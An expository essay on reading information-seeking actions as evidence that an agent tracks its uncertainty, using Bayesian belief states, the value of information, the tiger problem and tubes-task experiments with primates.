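# Information-seeking actions as evidence that an agent tracks its own uncertainty

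## What it means for an agent to track its uncertainty

An information-seeking action is an action whose benefit comes at least partly from what the agent observes as a result. Examples include a monkey inspecting two hiding places before picking one, a robot stopping to read a sign, and a language model running a search before answering a question. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers often take this behavior as a sign that the agent tracks its own uncertainty. An agent tracks its uncertainty when it has an internal state that varies with how much uncertainty the evidence leaves, separately from the agent's best guess (the answer it takes to be most likely), and that guides what the agent does. An information-seeking action does not by itself establish that the agent has such a state, because a fixed rule such as "always look first" would produce some of the same actions without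 one.

Two agents each face two doors, one safe and one dangerous. Both agents' best guess is that the left door is safe, but one has heard a single faint clue and the other has heard ten clear ones. If each must walk through a door at once, both go left, and an observer can't tell them apart. We would need to observe something else to learn whether each agent keeps an internal record of how strong its evidence is.

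### Belief states and memory

The location of the safe door is a hidden state, which is a fact about the environment that matters for action but the agent does not directly observe. The agent has only its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that a history supports. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) breaks its use into four steps: choose starting probabilities, choose a model of how observations depend on the hidden state, observe, and update. Suppose the two doors start out equally likely to be safe, and a faint clue points to the safe door 60% of the time. The clue points left.

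| | Left door safe | Right door safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the clue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a clue that points left | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product of the two | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product divided by the total (0.50) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The agent with the faint clue should therefore give the left door a probability of 0.6. Suppose the other agent's ten clear clues all point left, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each clue multiplies the odds for the left door by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so all ten bring them to 1,048,576 to 1. Left is the best guess for both agents, but the first has a four in ten chance of being wrong and the second has about a one in a million chance.

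A probability distribution like this one, over hidden states and given everything observed and done so far, is a belief state. The term comes from the standard model of acting when the state is only partly observable, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and the chance of each observation in each state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

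b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where b(s) is the old probability of state *s*, T is the chance that the action leads from *s* to *s′*, and O is the chance of observing *o* on arrival. The sign ∝ means that one still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Their worked example is a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, and the probability of the fourth square rises to about 0.74. The agent observed a plain square both times,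 but its belief state changed. An agent that responded only to its latest observation would have to do the same thing after both moves.

Acting well here requires memory, meaning any internal state that carries information from past observations to present action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) writes memory as a function of the history, M = f(h), where the history affects the agent's choices only through M. This definition does not specify what the memory holds. The agent at the doors might store every clue. It might instead keep a running score, adding 0.41 for a faint clue that points left and 1.39 for a clear one (the logarithms of 1.5 and 4) and subtracting for clues that point right, or it might store only "left".

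The recording and the score are both sufficient statistics, meaning they summarize past observations without losing anything needed for the inference or decision at hand. The sign of the score gives the best guess and its size gives the certainty, 0.41 for one agent and 13.9 for the other. The word "left" is not sufficient for every decision about the doors, because it is the same for both agents. Kaelbling and colleagues make this point about POMDPs in general. The belief state is always a sufficient statistic, but the most probable state alone is only sometimes enough to act on, since a lost agent may do better to ask for directions or look for a landmark. As Nayebi points out, the classical results establish that an agent can behave optimally using a belief state, but not that it must contain one.

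Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, stress that uncertainty is a property of an observer's belief, not a feature of the world like the tilt of a line or the color of an apple. Two agents facing the same doors can therefore differ in how uncertain they are. To find out how uncertain an agent is, an experimenter has to calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same evidence, or else estimate the uncertainty from the agent's behavior or internal activity. The agent's model of the evidence may also differ from the experimenter's.

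Behavior can distinguish the two agents once they have options beyond left and right. An experimenter can offer each agent a swap. Instead of winning if the left door is safe, the agent can take a lottery ticket that wins the same prize 80% of the time. An agent that puts the left door's chance of being safe at 0.6 should swap, and one that puts it at 0.999999 should not. By varying the lottery's chance of winning and noting where the agent switches, the experimenter can work out what probability of the left door being safe the agent is acting on. Nayebi proves that varying the chance is necessary, because in some pairs of environments an optimal agent places the same even-odds bet on every possible question about the future, even though the underlying probabilities differ.

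### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A successful swap experiment would still leave room for argument, because "the agent tracks its uncertainty" can stand for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the agent's behavior varies with how uncertain the evidence is. Walker and colleagues list behaviors that researchers have used as evidence of this, including how fast a subject responds, how long it waits for a reward, whether it opts out of a bet, and how heavily it weighs prior knowledge against the current input. But uncertainty rarely varies alone. A faint sound is both less informative and quieter, so an agent that just hesitates after quiet sounds would behave like one that tracks uncertainty. Researchers can tell the two kinds of agent apart by holding loudness fixed and changing the uncertainty another way. For example, ten loud clues that split evenly between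 two options leave the probability of each at 0.5. An agent that tracks uncertainty would hesitate here, while one that goes by loudness would not.

Another claim is that the agent stores information in memory from which one could compute its uncertainty. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) measure how much information brain activity carries about a feature as a share of all there is to know about that feature, so a score of 1 means one could infer the feature without error. An agent can score high without using the information. The agent with the recording would get a perfect score even if it never played the recording back. Information can only stay constant or shrink as it passes along a causal chain, so the earliest stages of vision carry at least as much information about what an object is as the later areas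 that seem to recognize it, and a sophisticated enough decoder can extract the object's category from those early stages. Pohl and colleagues also describe a region that only picks up spillover from its neighbors. Its activity would correlate with the ripeness of an apple and with the decision to eat it, but would play no part in the decision.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the stored information as uncertainty, across different decisions. Pohl and colleagues insist that use is a causal notion, so correlations between activity and behavior cannot establish it. Use across different decisions matters just as much, because an agent can master a single task without computing probabilities. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, observe that the best action is ultimately a function of the observations. An agent can learn that function directly through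 long practice on one task, but may have to relearn it when the task changes. In their example, a person is looking for a bicycle in a crowded parking station when a car blocks the way to the right. A person who has probabilities for where the bicycle is can keep them and change only the value of turning right, whereas one who has learned only which views call for which turns has to learn again.

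Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, tested people on a change of this kind. Participants guessed where a coin had landed in a pond. Their hint was five dots representing splashes, either tightly clustered or scattered, and the person throwing the coin was either accurate or erratic. Participants trained on some pairings of thrower and splashes, such as accurate with tight and erratic with scattered, and then met a new pairing without being shown where the coin had landed. The researchers scored how far each person shifted their reliance on the splashes, relative to the shift Bayes' rule prescribed given that person's own estimates of how reliable the throwers and splashes were. A score of 1 is a complete adjustment and 0 is none. The average was 0.59 for people who had learned the two throwers one after the other and 0.46 for people who had learned them mixed together,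 a difference that could be due to chance.

*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* describes an earlier experiment that seemed more encouraging, because people changed their weighting immediately when they met an untrained pairing. The two results are compatible, since an adjustment can be immediate and still be much too small. If people adjust only about halfway on a task this simple, it makes little sense to treat the use claim as all or nothing for any other agent.

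A claim that an agent uses its uncertainty should also specify what the uncertainty is about. Koblinger and colleagues distinguish agents that represent uncertainty only about the variable the current decision depends on from agents that represent uncertainty about many variables at once. The cyclist might assign probabilities to the places the bicycle could be, but have only a best guess about the color of each bicycle in view.

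### Uncertainty about the world and knowledge of one's own mind

Nothing so far requires the agent to know anything about itself, since the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 are about the doors. An agent that follows the rule "listen again while the running score is below 3" uses its uncertainty well without thinking about its own thinking.

Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that whether a thought is metacognitive depends on what it is about, and they use this point to challenge metacognitive readings of animal experiments. The thought "The left-hand line is longer" is about the world, however weakly one believes it, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is about oneself. For them, monitoring or controlling another process is not enough to make a process metacognitive. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody counts it as thought about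 perception.

Others define metacognition more broadly, as monitoring one's own cognitive states and using the result to control behavior. Proust (2019) defends a "procedural" form of it, in which an agent reliably monitors its progress toward an informational goal without representing its mental states as mental states. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it also involves the factual question of whether acting well on uncertainty and judging one's own uncertainty draw on the same capacity. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states, including some autistic people, would still decline hard trials sensibly but be worse at judging how sure they are.

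Carruthers and Williams later ran a test with three colleagues. Autistic adults did as well as a matched comparison group on a task that let them decline difficult trials, but worse on a task that asked them to state their confidence. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Carruthers and Williams concede that declining a trial might still rest on a separate, implicit kind of metacognition. Noisy measurements can also produce a near-zero correlation. Still, the result fits the view that an agent can act on uncertainty about the world without drawing on knowledge of its own mind.

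### Why begin with actions

Three kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Actions show how the agent's choices change with the evidence, the stakes and the opportunities to learn more. In decoding, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity, such as the probability of the left door, from the agent's internal activity. In intervention, they change that activity directly and observe how the agent behaves.

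Actions are the natural place to start, partly because studying them requires no access to an agent's internals. The same kind of experiment works on a monkey, a person, a small trained network and a commercial language model that outsiders can't inspect. Actions can also show that an agent uses information, whereas decoding the information from its internal states shows only that it is stored. If two agents have the same current input and options but reliably choose differently because one had better evidence earlier, something in memory has carried that difference to the choice.

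Information-seeking actions are also useful evidence because they are hard to learn from rewards alone, which Koblinger and colleagues explain with eye movements. A glance almost never brings a reward directly. An agent that represents probabilities can choose the glance that it expects to leave it least uncertain or to most improve its next decision. Without probabilities, it would have to learn whole combinations of where to look and what to do next, from rewards that come late and are hard to trace to any one glance. People searching a scene adjust their eye movements almost optimally when the lighting changes drastically, which would be hard to explain if they had to learn each combination separately. With enough practice in one setting, though, an agent could make the right glances out of habit, so a well-placed glance is stronger evidence that the agent tracks its uncertainty when the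 situation is new to it.

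## Why an agent with only a best guess would not pay to look

Looking costs something, if only the time it takes. An agent that has probabilities can estimate beforehand whether a look is worth the cost, by comparing how well it expects to do if it acts now with how well it expects to do if it looks first. The difference is the value of information: the expected gain in later decisions from an observation, before subtracting its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this quantity to decide when a language model should put a question to its user. In symbols,

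value of information = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a)

where EU(a) is the expected payoff of action *a* on present evidence, P(o) is the chance of observing *o*, and EU(a | o) is the expected payoff of *a* after that observation.

The agent that has heard one faint clue gives the left door a 0.6 chance of being safe. If choosing the safe door is worth 1 and choosing the other is worth 0, acting now is worth 0.6. A clear clue, correct 80% of the time, would point left with probability 0.56, and the left door would then be safe with probability 0.857. It would point right with probability 0.44, and the right door would then be safe with probability 0.727. The agent would follow the clue either way, so its chance of choosing the safe door would be 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727, or 0.8. The clue is therefore worth 0.2 to the agent.

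A free observation can never have negative value for an agent like this, because the agent can choose a different action for each answer or ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the value is zero only if every answer leads to the same action or the agent is already certain what the answer will be.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in response to a puzzle about why anyone should prefer probabilities that rest on more evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. It later appeared in statistics textbooks by Savage (1954) and by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Ronald Howard's 1966 work on "information value theory" made the idea a standard tool for deciding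 which tests and surveys to buy.

Now suppose that an agent treats its best guess, the left door, as certain. It expects to get 1 by acting now. Under Bayes' rule, no clue can change a probability of 1, so after looking, the agent would still go left and still expect to get 1. The value of information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent would not give up anything to look. This holds whether the guess rests on one faint clue or ten clear ones.

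The argument also works for a less stubborn agent. It might store only the word "left" but replace it with "right" when it meets strong contrary evidence. Looking would then help the agent, but it couldn't foresee this, because from "the left door is safe" it can predict only that a look will confirm it. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) describes learning systems with this limitation, which keep a single estimate of how their environment works and plan as though it were correct.

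If an agent gives something up to look because of what it might learn, it must treat more than one answer as possible and expect that some answer would change what it does. An agent with only a best guess does neither, which is the main reason to read information-seeking actions as evidence that an agent tracks its uncertainty.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small problem that became a standard test case for planning programs. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time.

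Each sound multiplies or divides the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, so a sound from the left cancels one from the right. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. If *p* is the probability that the door on the quieter side is safe, the expected reward for opening that door is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100.

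Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The agent can wait for a fixed lead before opening. For each choice of lead, the last column gives the value of the whole game, which is the value of opening minus the average total penalty for the listening needed to reach that lead.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Probability that the door is safe | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Value of the whole game |
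| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best rule is to open at a lead of three. At that lead, even perfect knowledge would raise the agent's expected payoff only from 9.4 to 10, which is less than the cost of one more listen. If listening were 95% accurate, the best rule would be to open at a lead of two.

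An agent that treats its best guess as certain does much worse. After one sound from the right, it concludes that the left door is safe. It expects a reward of 10 from opening that door at once and 9 from listening again first, so it opens the door and finds the tiger 15% of the time. An agent that has heard three more sounds from the right than from the left has the same best guess, so the two should act differently only because they differ in how likely they are to be wrong.

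At a lead of two, listening is worth 7.8 and opening a door is worth 6.7, but only because the agent can listen again if it hears a contrary sound. If it had to open a door straight after its next listen, it would gain nothing from that listen, because the lead would move to three or to one and the agent would open the same door in both cases. An agent that valued each listen as if it were the last would therefore stop listening after the first sound.

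In Kaelbling and colleagues' own version, the game restarts after each door is opened, with the tiger placed at random, and later rewards count for less. The best rule is then to open a door at a lead of two, because every extra listen delays the next round's rewards. This result depends little on the discount factor. It holds at 0.75 per step, which *POMDP Example Domains* gives for the original problem, and at 0.95, which a later variant uses. When listening is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues' agent waits for a lead of five.

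An agent can follow any of these rules by keeping a count of the sounds, without calculating a probability.

### What a price reveals

The most an agent will pay for a look indicates how uncertain it is. If a guess between two options earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, an agent that gives one option probability *p* expects to earn max(p, 1 − p) by guessing now, and 1 by first getting an answer that is always correct. The answer is therefore worth 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. An agent that pays 0.2 but refuses to pay 0.3 puts that chance between 20% and 30%.

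By this measure, the agent with one faint clue should pay up to 0.4 for a perfect answer, and the agent with ten clear clues should pay up to about a millionth. An agent that stores only its best guess, "left", might habitually pay 0.2 for a look, but it would pay the same amount in both situations. An agent's behavior is evidence that it tracks its uncertainty if the amount it will pay changes with the strength of its clues while its best guess stays the same. Like the lottery swaps described earlier, this method measures the agent's confidence, but it uses a purchase that the agent might make in the ordinary course of a task.

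A clue that is right with probability *q* is worth q − max(p, 1 − p) when that is positive, and otherwise nothing. Someone who is 70% sure should pay up to 0.1 for a clue that is 80% accurate but nothing for one that is 60% accurate, because they would keep their guess even if the clue contradicted it. A subject that refuses to pay may therefore be confident in its guess, or it may doubt the clue's accuracy.

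### Predictions about when agents should look

The tiger problem also lets us predict exactly how looking should change with the circumstances. Each row below changes one number in the single game and keeps the others fixed.

| Version of the problem | Lead at which the best rule opens a door |
| --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 3 |
| Listening costs 5 | 2 |
| Listening costs 10 | 1 |
| Listening costs 40 | 0 |
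| The tiger costs 10 | 2 |
| The tiger costs nothing | 1 |
| Listening is 95% accurate | 2 |
| Listening is 50% accurate | 0 |

An agent that weighs the value of information should look less often when it must give up more to look, and more often when more is at stake. Researchers have tested both predictions in animals. Varying the stakes helps show whether an agent weighs the value of information or only its confidence. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure will ask as often about a trivial choice as about a serious one. Dong and colleagues compared rules of this kind with one that calculates the value of each question, on tasks that included guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. The calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning.

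The last two rows show why the number of looks is a poor measure of uncertainty by itself. An agent has no reason to listen when the clues are worthless, and needs to listen only a few times when they are very accurate. An experimenter comparing two subjects' uncertainty therefore has to give them equally accurate clues.

Other things equal, an agent should also look more when it is more uncertain, but only if the uncertainty bears on its choice. An agent that knows where the tiger is may not know whether it is asleep, but has no reason to find out if it will open the other door anyway. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, apply this in a planning program that ignores observations when they would add little to the expected reward. They point out that two observations can lead to very different belief states in which the same actions are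 still best. They criticize planners that only try to reduce uncertainty, since the total amount of uncertainty does not determine what an observation is worth.

Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, cites a proof that widening the range of payoffs an agent considers possible does not always make information more valuable. In the simple two-option problems he reviews, information is worth most when the options look equally good, because even slight evidence can then change the choice. So an experimenter should expect the most looking when a decision is close, and none when no answer could change the decision, however uncertain the subject may be. An agent that looks equally often in both situations is not responding to the value of information.

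### What the reading assumes

To infer an agent's uncertainty from the price it pays to look, the experimenter must know everything the agent gives up. A subject that pays 0.2 and also spends effort it values at 0.1 gives up 0.3 in total. The agent's attitude to risk also affects the price it will pay. Bickel imagines an oil company considering a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million if the company cares only about expected profit, and $4.90 million if it is moderately averse to risk. The company's beliefs are the same in both cases, so someone who ignored its risk aversion would mistake the higher price for a sign of greater uncertainty.

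The agent must also expect looking to leave its options intact, and expect to use the answer well. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every observation and then picks the worst option. Someone who foresaw this about themselves would have good reason to refuse free information, however uncertain they were.

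An agent that tracks its uncertainty may also fail to look because it plans poorly. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) examines programs that keep a full probability distribution over hidden states but take shortcuts when they plan. Those that assume their uncertainty will never change would never listen for the tiger, because they count the penalty for listening and none of the benefit. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) identifies a similar fault in learners that average over everything they consider possible but plan as if they would stick to the same policy whatever they observed next. *Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) describes a learner that draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. It can't learn to ask a question or consult a map, since neither would be worth doing in an environment it already knew. All of these agents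 have a record of their uncertainty, so failing to look is much weaker evidence about whether an agent tracks its uncertainty than looking is.

Bad planning can also make an agent look for the wrong reason. Some of the programs that Arora and colleagues examine assume that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, whatever it is. Arora and colleagues conclude that these programs, too, would never listen, but their formula implies that they would. In their version of the problem, opening the safe door earns a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening subtracts 1. The formula gives listening a value of 99 and opening a door a value of 50. Such a program would listen, but only as a way of waiting for the uncertainty to vanish by itself.

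Something similar happens in Kaelbling and colleagues' game when the agent has one decision left. If it has no idea where the tiger is, it should listen, because listening loses 1 point and opening a door at random loses 45 on average. It will never use what it hears. An experimenter can detect both cases by offering a silent wait with a slightly smaller penalty than listening. An agent that wants the information will still listen, and the others will wait.

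Finally, the agent might value information for its own sake. Designers of learning programs often build this in. Ambrogioni contrasts curiosity-based methods, which reward new information in itself, with his own, which rewards it only for the additional reward it is expected to bring. *BAMDP Shaping* explains that a bonus for informative behavior can make up for a learner's failure to foresee the benefits of learning. A program with such a bonus may look often and in sensible places without estimating what the information is worth.

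An experimenter can measure a subject's liking for information itself by offering answers that arrive too late to affect the choice. Suppose the subject pays up to 0.1 for a late answer and up to 0.2 for a timely one. If its liking for information adds the same amount to both prices, only 0.1 of the 0.2 reflects doubt about its guess, so it is about 90% sure, not the 80% that the full 0.2 would imply.

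## Checking before committing: experiments with animals

Much of the research on information-seeking in animals builds on an experiment, now called the tubes task, that Call and Carpenter published in 2001. Hampton (2009) describes the procedure in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes. On "seen" trials the animal watches the food go in, and on "unseen" trials it does not. The animal can then bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one, and it gets the food only if it chooses the right tube. An animal that weighs the value of information should look first on unseen trials and choose at once on seen ones.

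In Call and Carpenter's experiments, chimpanzees, orangutans and human children all looked more often when they had not seen the reward being hidden, and later studies found the same in bonobos and gorillas. In 2004, Hampton and two colleagues adapted the task for rhesus monkeys, using four tubes and a clear screen that let the monkeys look for two seconds before they could choose. Most of these monkeys also looked much more often when they had not seen the food go in (Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara, 2023, *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*).

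Over many trials, an animal might simply learn that looking helps in one kind of trial and not in the other. Rosati and Santos avoided this problem by giving free-ranging rhesus monkeys one trial each. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don't Know Something?* describes their test of 120 monkeys on an apparatus the animals had not encountered before. The researchers put food into one of two tubes with a gap in the middle. Scientific American reported that 27 of 30 monkeys began by peering into the gap when they had not seen which tube held the food, compared with 13 when they had. When there was only one tube, fewer than a third approached the middle.

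Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, give fuller figures for ten free-ranging macaques, which they tested with four tubes. To show a monkey where the food was, the experimenter pushed a finger into only one tube. To hide the location, she passed the food from hand to hand and then pushed her fingers into all four tubes, leaving the food in one.

| | Monkey knows the location | Monkey does not know |
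| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with at least one look | 44% | 82% |
| Correct choices after looking | 100% | 82% |
| Correct choices without looking | 99% | 25% |

A monkey that does not know where the food is has a one in four chance of choosing the right tube without looking. Finding the food first makes success certain, so a full search raises the expected reward by three quarters of a piece of food. When the monkey already knows the location, looking raises it by about a hundredth of a piece. Eight of the ten monkeys looked significantly more often when they did not know where the food was. The monkeys still made mistakes after looking, largely because they sometimes chose after finding only one or two tubes empty.

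The main result is the difference between the two columns. The overall rates of looking mean little, because the experimenters adjusted the height of the tubes in each session until the monkey looked on an intermediate share of trials.

### Searching until food appears

An animal could produce the same difference through a simple habit of going to food if it knows where some is, and otherwise searching until it finds some. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* raises this possibility for the original ape results. An animal with this habit must remember where the food is, but it doesn't need any record of how reliable that memory is.

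This habit does not easily explain several results with apes. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe apes that looked less often after the experimenter shook the correct tube and made the food rattle, although they had not seen the food. On 17% to 34% of trials, depending on the species, apes looked into an empty tube and then chose the correct one without checking it. When language-trained chimpanzees did not already know what was in a box, they looked inside before naming the item, so they were looking for the answer to a question rather than a place to reach. In *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, apes also searched for tools, mainly when they had not seen them beforehand, and more when the tools were completely hidden than when they were partly visible.

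Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, went further by making three chimpanzees give up the chance to choose immediately if they wanted to look. The experimenters hid food in one of five lidded containers on a tray, then opened one container to show that it held the food or was empty. A chimpanzee could point to a container at once or take a piece of pipe to lift the lids. If it took the pipe, the experimenters pulled the tray back and would not accept a choice until the chimpanzee returned the pipe.

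At first the experimenters gave the chimpanzees the pipe on every trial, and they used it to recheck the container where they had just seen the food. Once the chimpanzees had to choose between the pipe and the tray, they gradually learned to take the pipe mainly after seeing an empty container. When the experimenters later moved the pipe to the next enclosure, no chimpanzee fetched it after seeing the food. After seeing an empty container, Lana and Sherman fetched it on 75% of trials and Mercury on 95%.

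In the final experiment, the experimenters sometimes hid only a grape and sometimes hid a grape and a marshmallow, which the chimpanzees preferred. They showed the chimpanzees the food before hiding it, and then opened the container with the grape. An animal that goes to food as soon as it finds some would point to the grape in both cases. All three chimpanzees took the pipe more often when a marshmallow was also hidden, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. They were still far from perfect, and Lana took the pipe on only about half of the trials in which she needed it.

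Perdue and colleagues also opened four empty containers at once, which left only one place for the food. Sherman usually pointed straight to the fifth container, but Lana and Mercury took the pipe as often as they did after seeing one empty container. Mercury may have worked out the answer and wanted to confirm it, since he lifted only the fifth lid on 9 of the 14 trials in which he took the pipe.

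O'Madagain and colleagues tested whether conflicting evidence also makes chimpanzees look. A chimpanzee chose between two boxes with windows, one holding a larger treat than the other. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that the treats were seen through lenses that made them look larger or smaller. When the new view contradicted their first choice, chimpanzees and five-year-old children peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees had already seen food in both boxes, so a habit of searching until food appears does not explain why they looked. Surprise might explain it, since the treats had seemed to change size.

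### Looking for the right thing

Most versions of the tubes task offer only one way to look, so they can show that an animal looks when it lacks information but not whether it knows which information it lacks. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, gave nine capuchins two ways to look. Each of three cups had an upper and a lower compartment. A monkey could see into the upper ones by standing up and into the lower ones by crouching. Only one cup had food in both compartments, and the monkey got the most food by pointing to that one. The experimenters let the monkey watch them fill both sets of compartments, only one set, or neither. A monkey that kept track of what it had missed would stand up if it had not seen the upper compartments filled and crouch if it had not seen the lower ones filled.

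The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not choose the kind of peek that would show them what they had missed. In the first experiment they picked the best cup 58% of the time after an appropriate peek and 48% of the time otherwise, not a significant difference. Sixteen monkeys, including eight of the nine, did another version in which lids blocked access to the food in some cups. They also peeked more when they could not see the cups, but did not adjust how they peeked to whether they needed to find the food or an open cup. Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins seek information selectively but not strategically.

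Even the evidence of selectivity is limited. Opaque cups look different from transparent ones, so the monkeys could have followed the rule "peek at cups you can't see through". In a follow-up session, every cup was opaque and the monkeys could not peek until the experimenters had finished filling them. Their peeking did not differ significantly between trials in which they had watched all the food go in and trials in which they had watched none. But each monkey had only one such session of 16 trials, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

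### Competition between looking and reaching

According to another explanation, an animal that remembers where the food is has a strong urge to reach for it. An animal that does not remember has no strong urge to reach for any tube, so it is more likely to do something else, such as look around. Hampton considers this "response competition" a possible explanation of the rhesus results, because the monkeys' opportunities to look and to choose overlapped.

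Testing animals with better food should help distinguish this account from one based on the value of information. Suppose an animal is 80% sure which tube holds the food, and values a piece of sweet potato at 1 and a peanut at 2. Suppose also that its urge to reach depends on how likely it is to get the food and how much it likes that food.

| | Sweet potato | Peanut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urge to reach (0.8 × value of food) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
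| What the animal does if its urge to look is always 1 | Looks | Reaches |
| Value of finding out for certain (0.2 × value of food) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| What the animal does if looking costs 0.3 | Reaches | Looks |

Better food should make an animal look less if looking simply competes with reaching for the food, but more if the animal looks because it is unsure where the food is. Call tested this with apes, which looked more often for better food even when they already knew where it was. As Subias and colleagues point out in their review, this contradicts the simple competition account, but the apes may also just enjoy looking at food they like.

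The wild macaques provide less support for either account. Overall, they looked about equally often for peanuts and for the sweet potato or carrot they liked less. Across about 40 comparisons of individual monkeys, two monkeys looked significantly less for peanuts in one condition and one looked significantly more. Chance alone would produce about two such results. Competition predicts that monkeys will look less for peanuts when they know the location, and the value of information predicts that they will look more for them when they don't, but neither effect appeared.

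Subias and colleagues also lowered the tubes to make looking harder. The share of trials in which the monkeys looked fell from 56% to 29% when they knew where the food was, and from 92% to 73% when they did not. Five monkeys tended to look less often only when they already knew. The researchers argue that this is evidence against the monkeys having learned to associate the experimenter's gestures with looking, because the extra effort should then have affected looking equally in both situations.

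However, the group figures do not support that argument. The odds of looking fell to about a third when the monkeys knew the location and to about a quarter when they did not, so a general reluctance to bend down could explain both drops. The second drop is smaller in percentage points because a rate of 92% is so close to the maximum. The chimpanzees with the pipe give clearer evidence that extra effort reduces looking most when looking is unnecessary, although they had also had more practice by the time fetching the pipe became harder.

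### Why animals check what they already know

The macaques looked on 44% of the trials in which they knew where the food was. When they looked, they checked the correct tube first 95% of the time, and they almost always chose correctly without looking, so they had not forgotten the location. Those correct choices included trials in which plugs in the tubes made looking impossible, so the monkeys were not just choosing without looking when their memory was good.

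Call compared this behavior to a traveler repeatedly checking for a passport, and named it the "passport effect". If missing a flight would cost $500 and the traveler is 99% sure that the passport is there, a check is worth $5, which easily justifies patting a pocket. The same reasoning could apply to an animal that is nearly certain, but a macaque that was 99% sure would gain only a hundredth of a piece of food on average by looking, so the look would have to take almost no effort to be worthwhile.

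Perner suggested instead that animals like looking at food. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, tested this with nine of the macaques. The experimenter put food into a single tube in full view and made the monkey wait ten seconds before taking the food. The monkeys could look during the wait, but there was nothing to find out and no choice to make. They looked on 25% of trials with the less preferred food and 53% with peanuts.

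The monkeys that looked most in the single-tube test were not those that looked most in the original four-tube task, although they should have been if the same liking explained the unnecessary looks in both. With the less preferred food, the monkeys that looked most at the single tube had looked least when they knew the answer in the four-tube task (a correlation of −0.76 among eight monkeys). With peanuts there was no clear relationship. Subias and colleagues suggest that impulsive monkeys may look when they have to wait but reach when they can. They do not rule out the passport effect. Eight monkeys are too few to settle the matter, but the single-tube test shows that a monkey will look at food it already knows about, and looks more often when it likes the food more.

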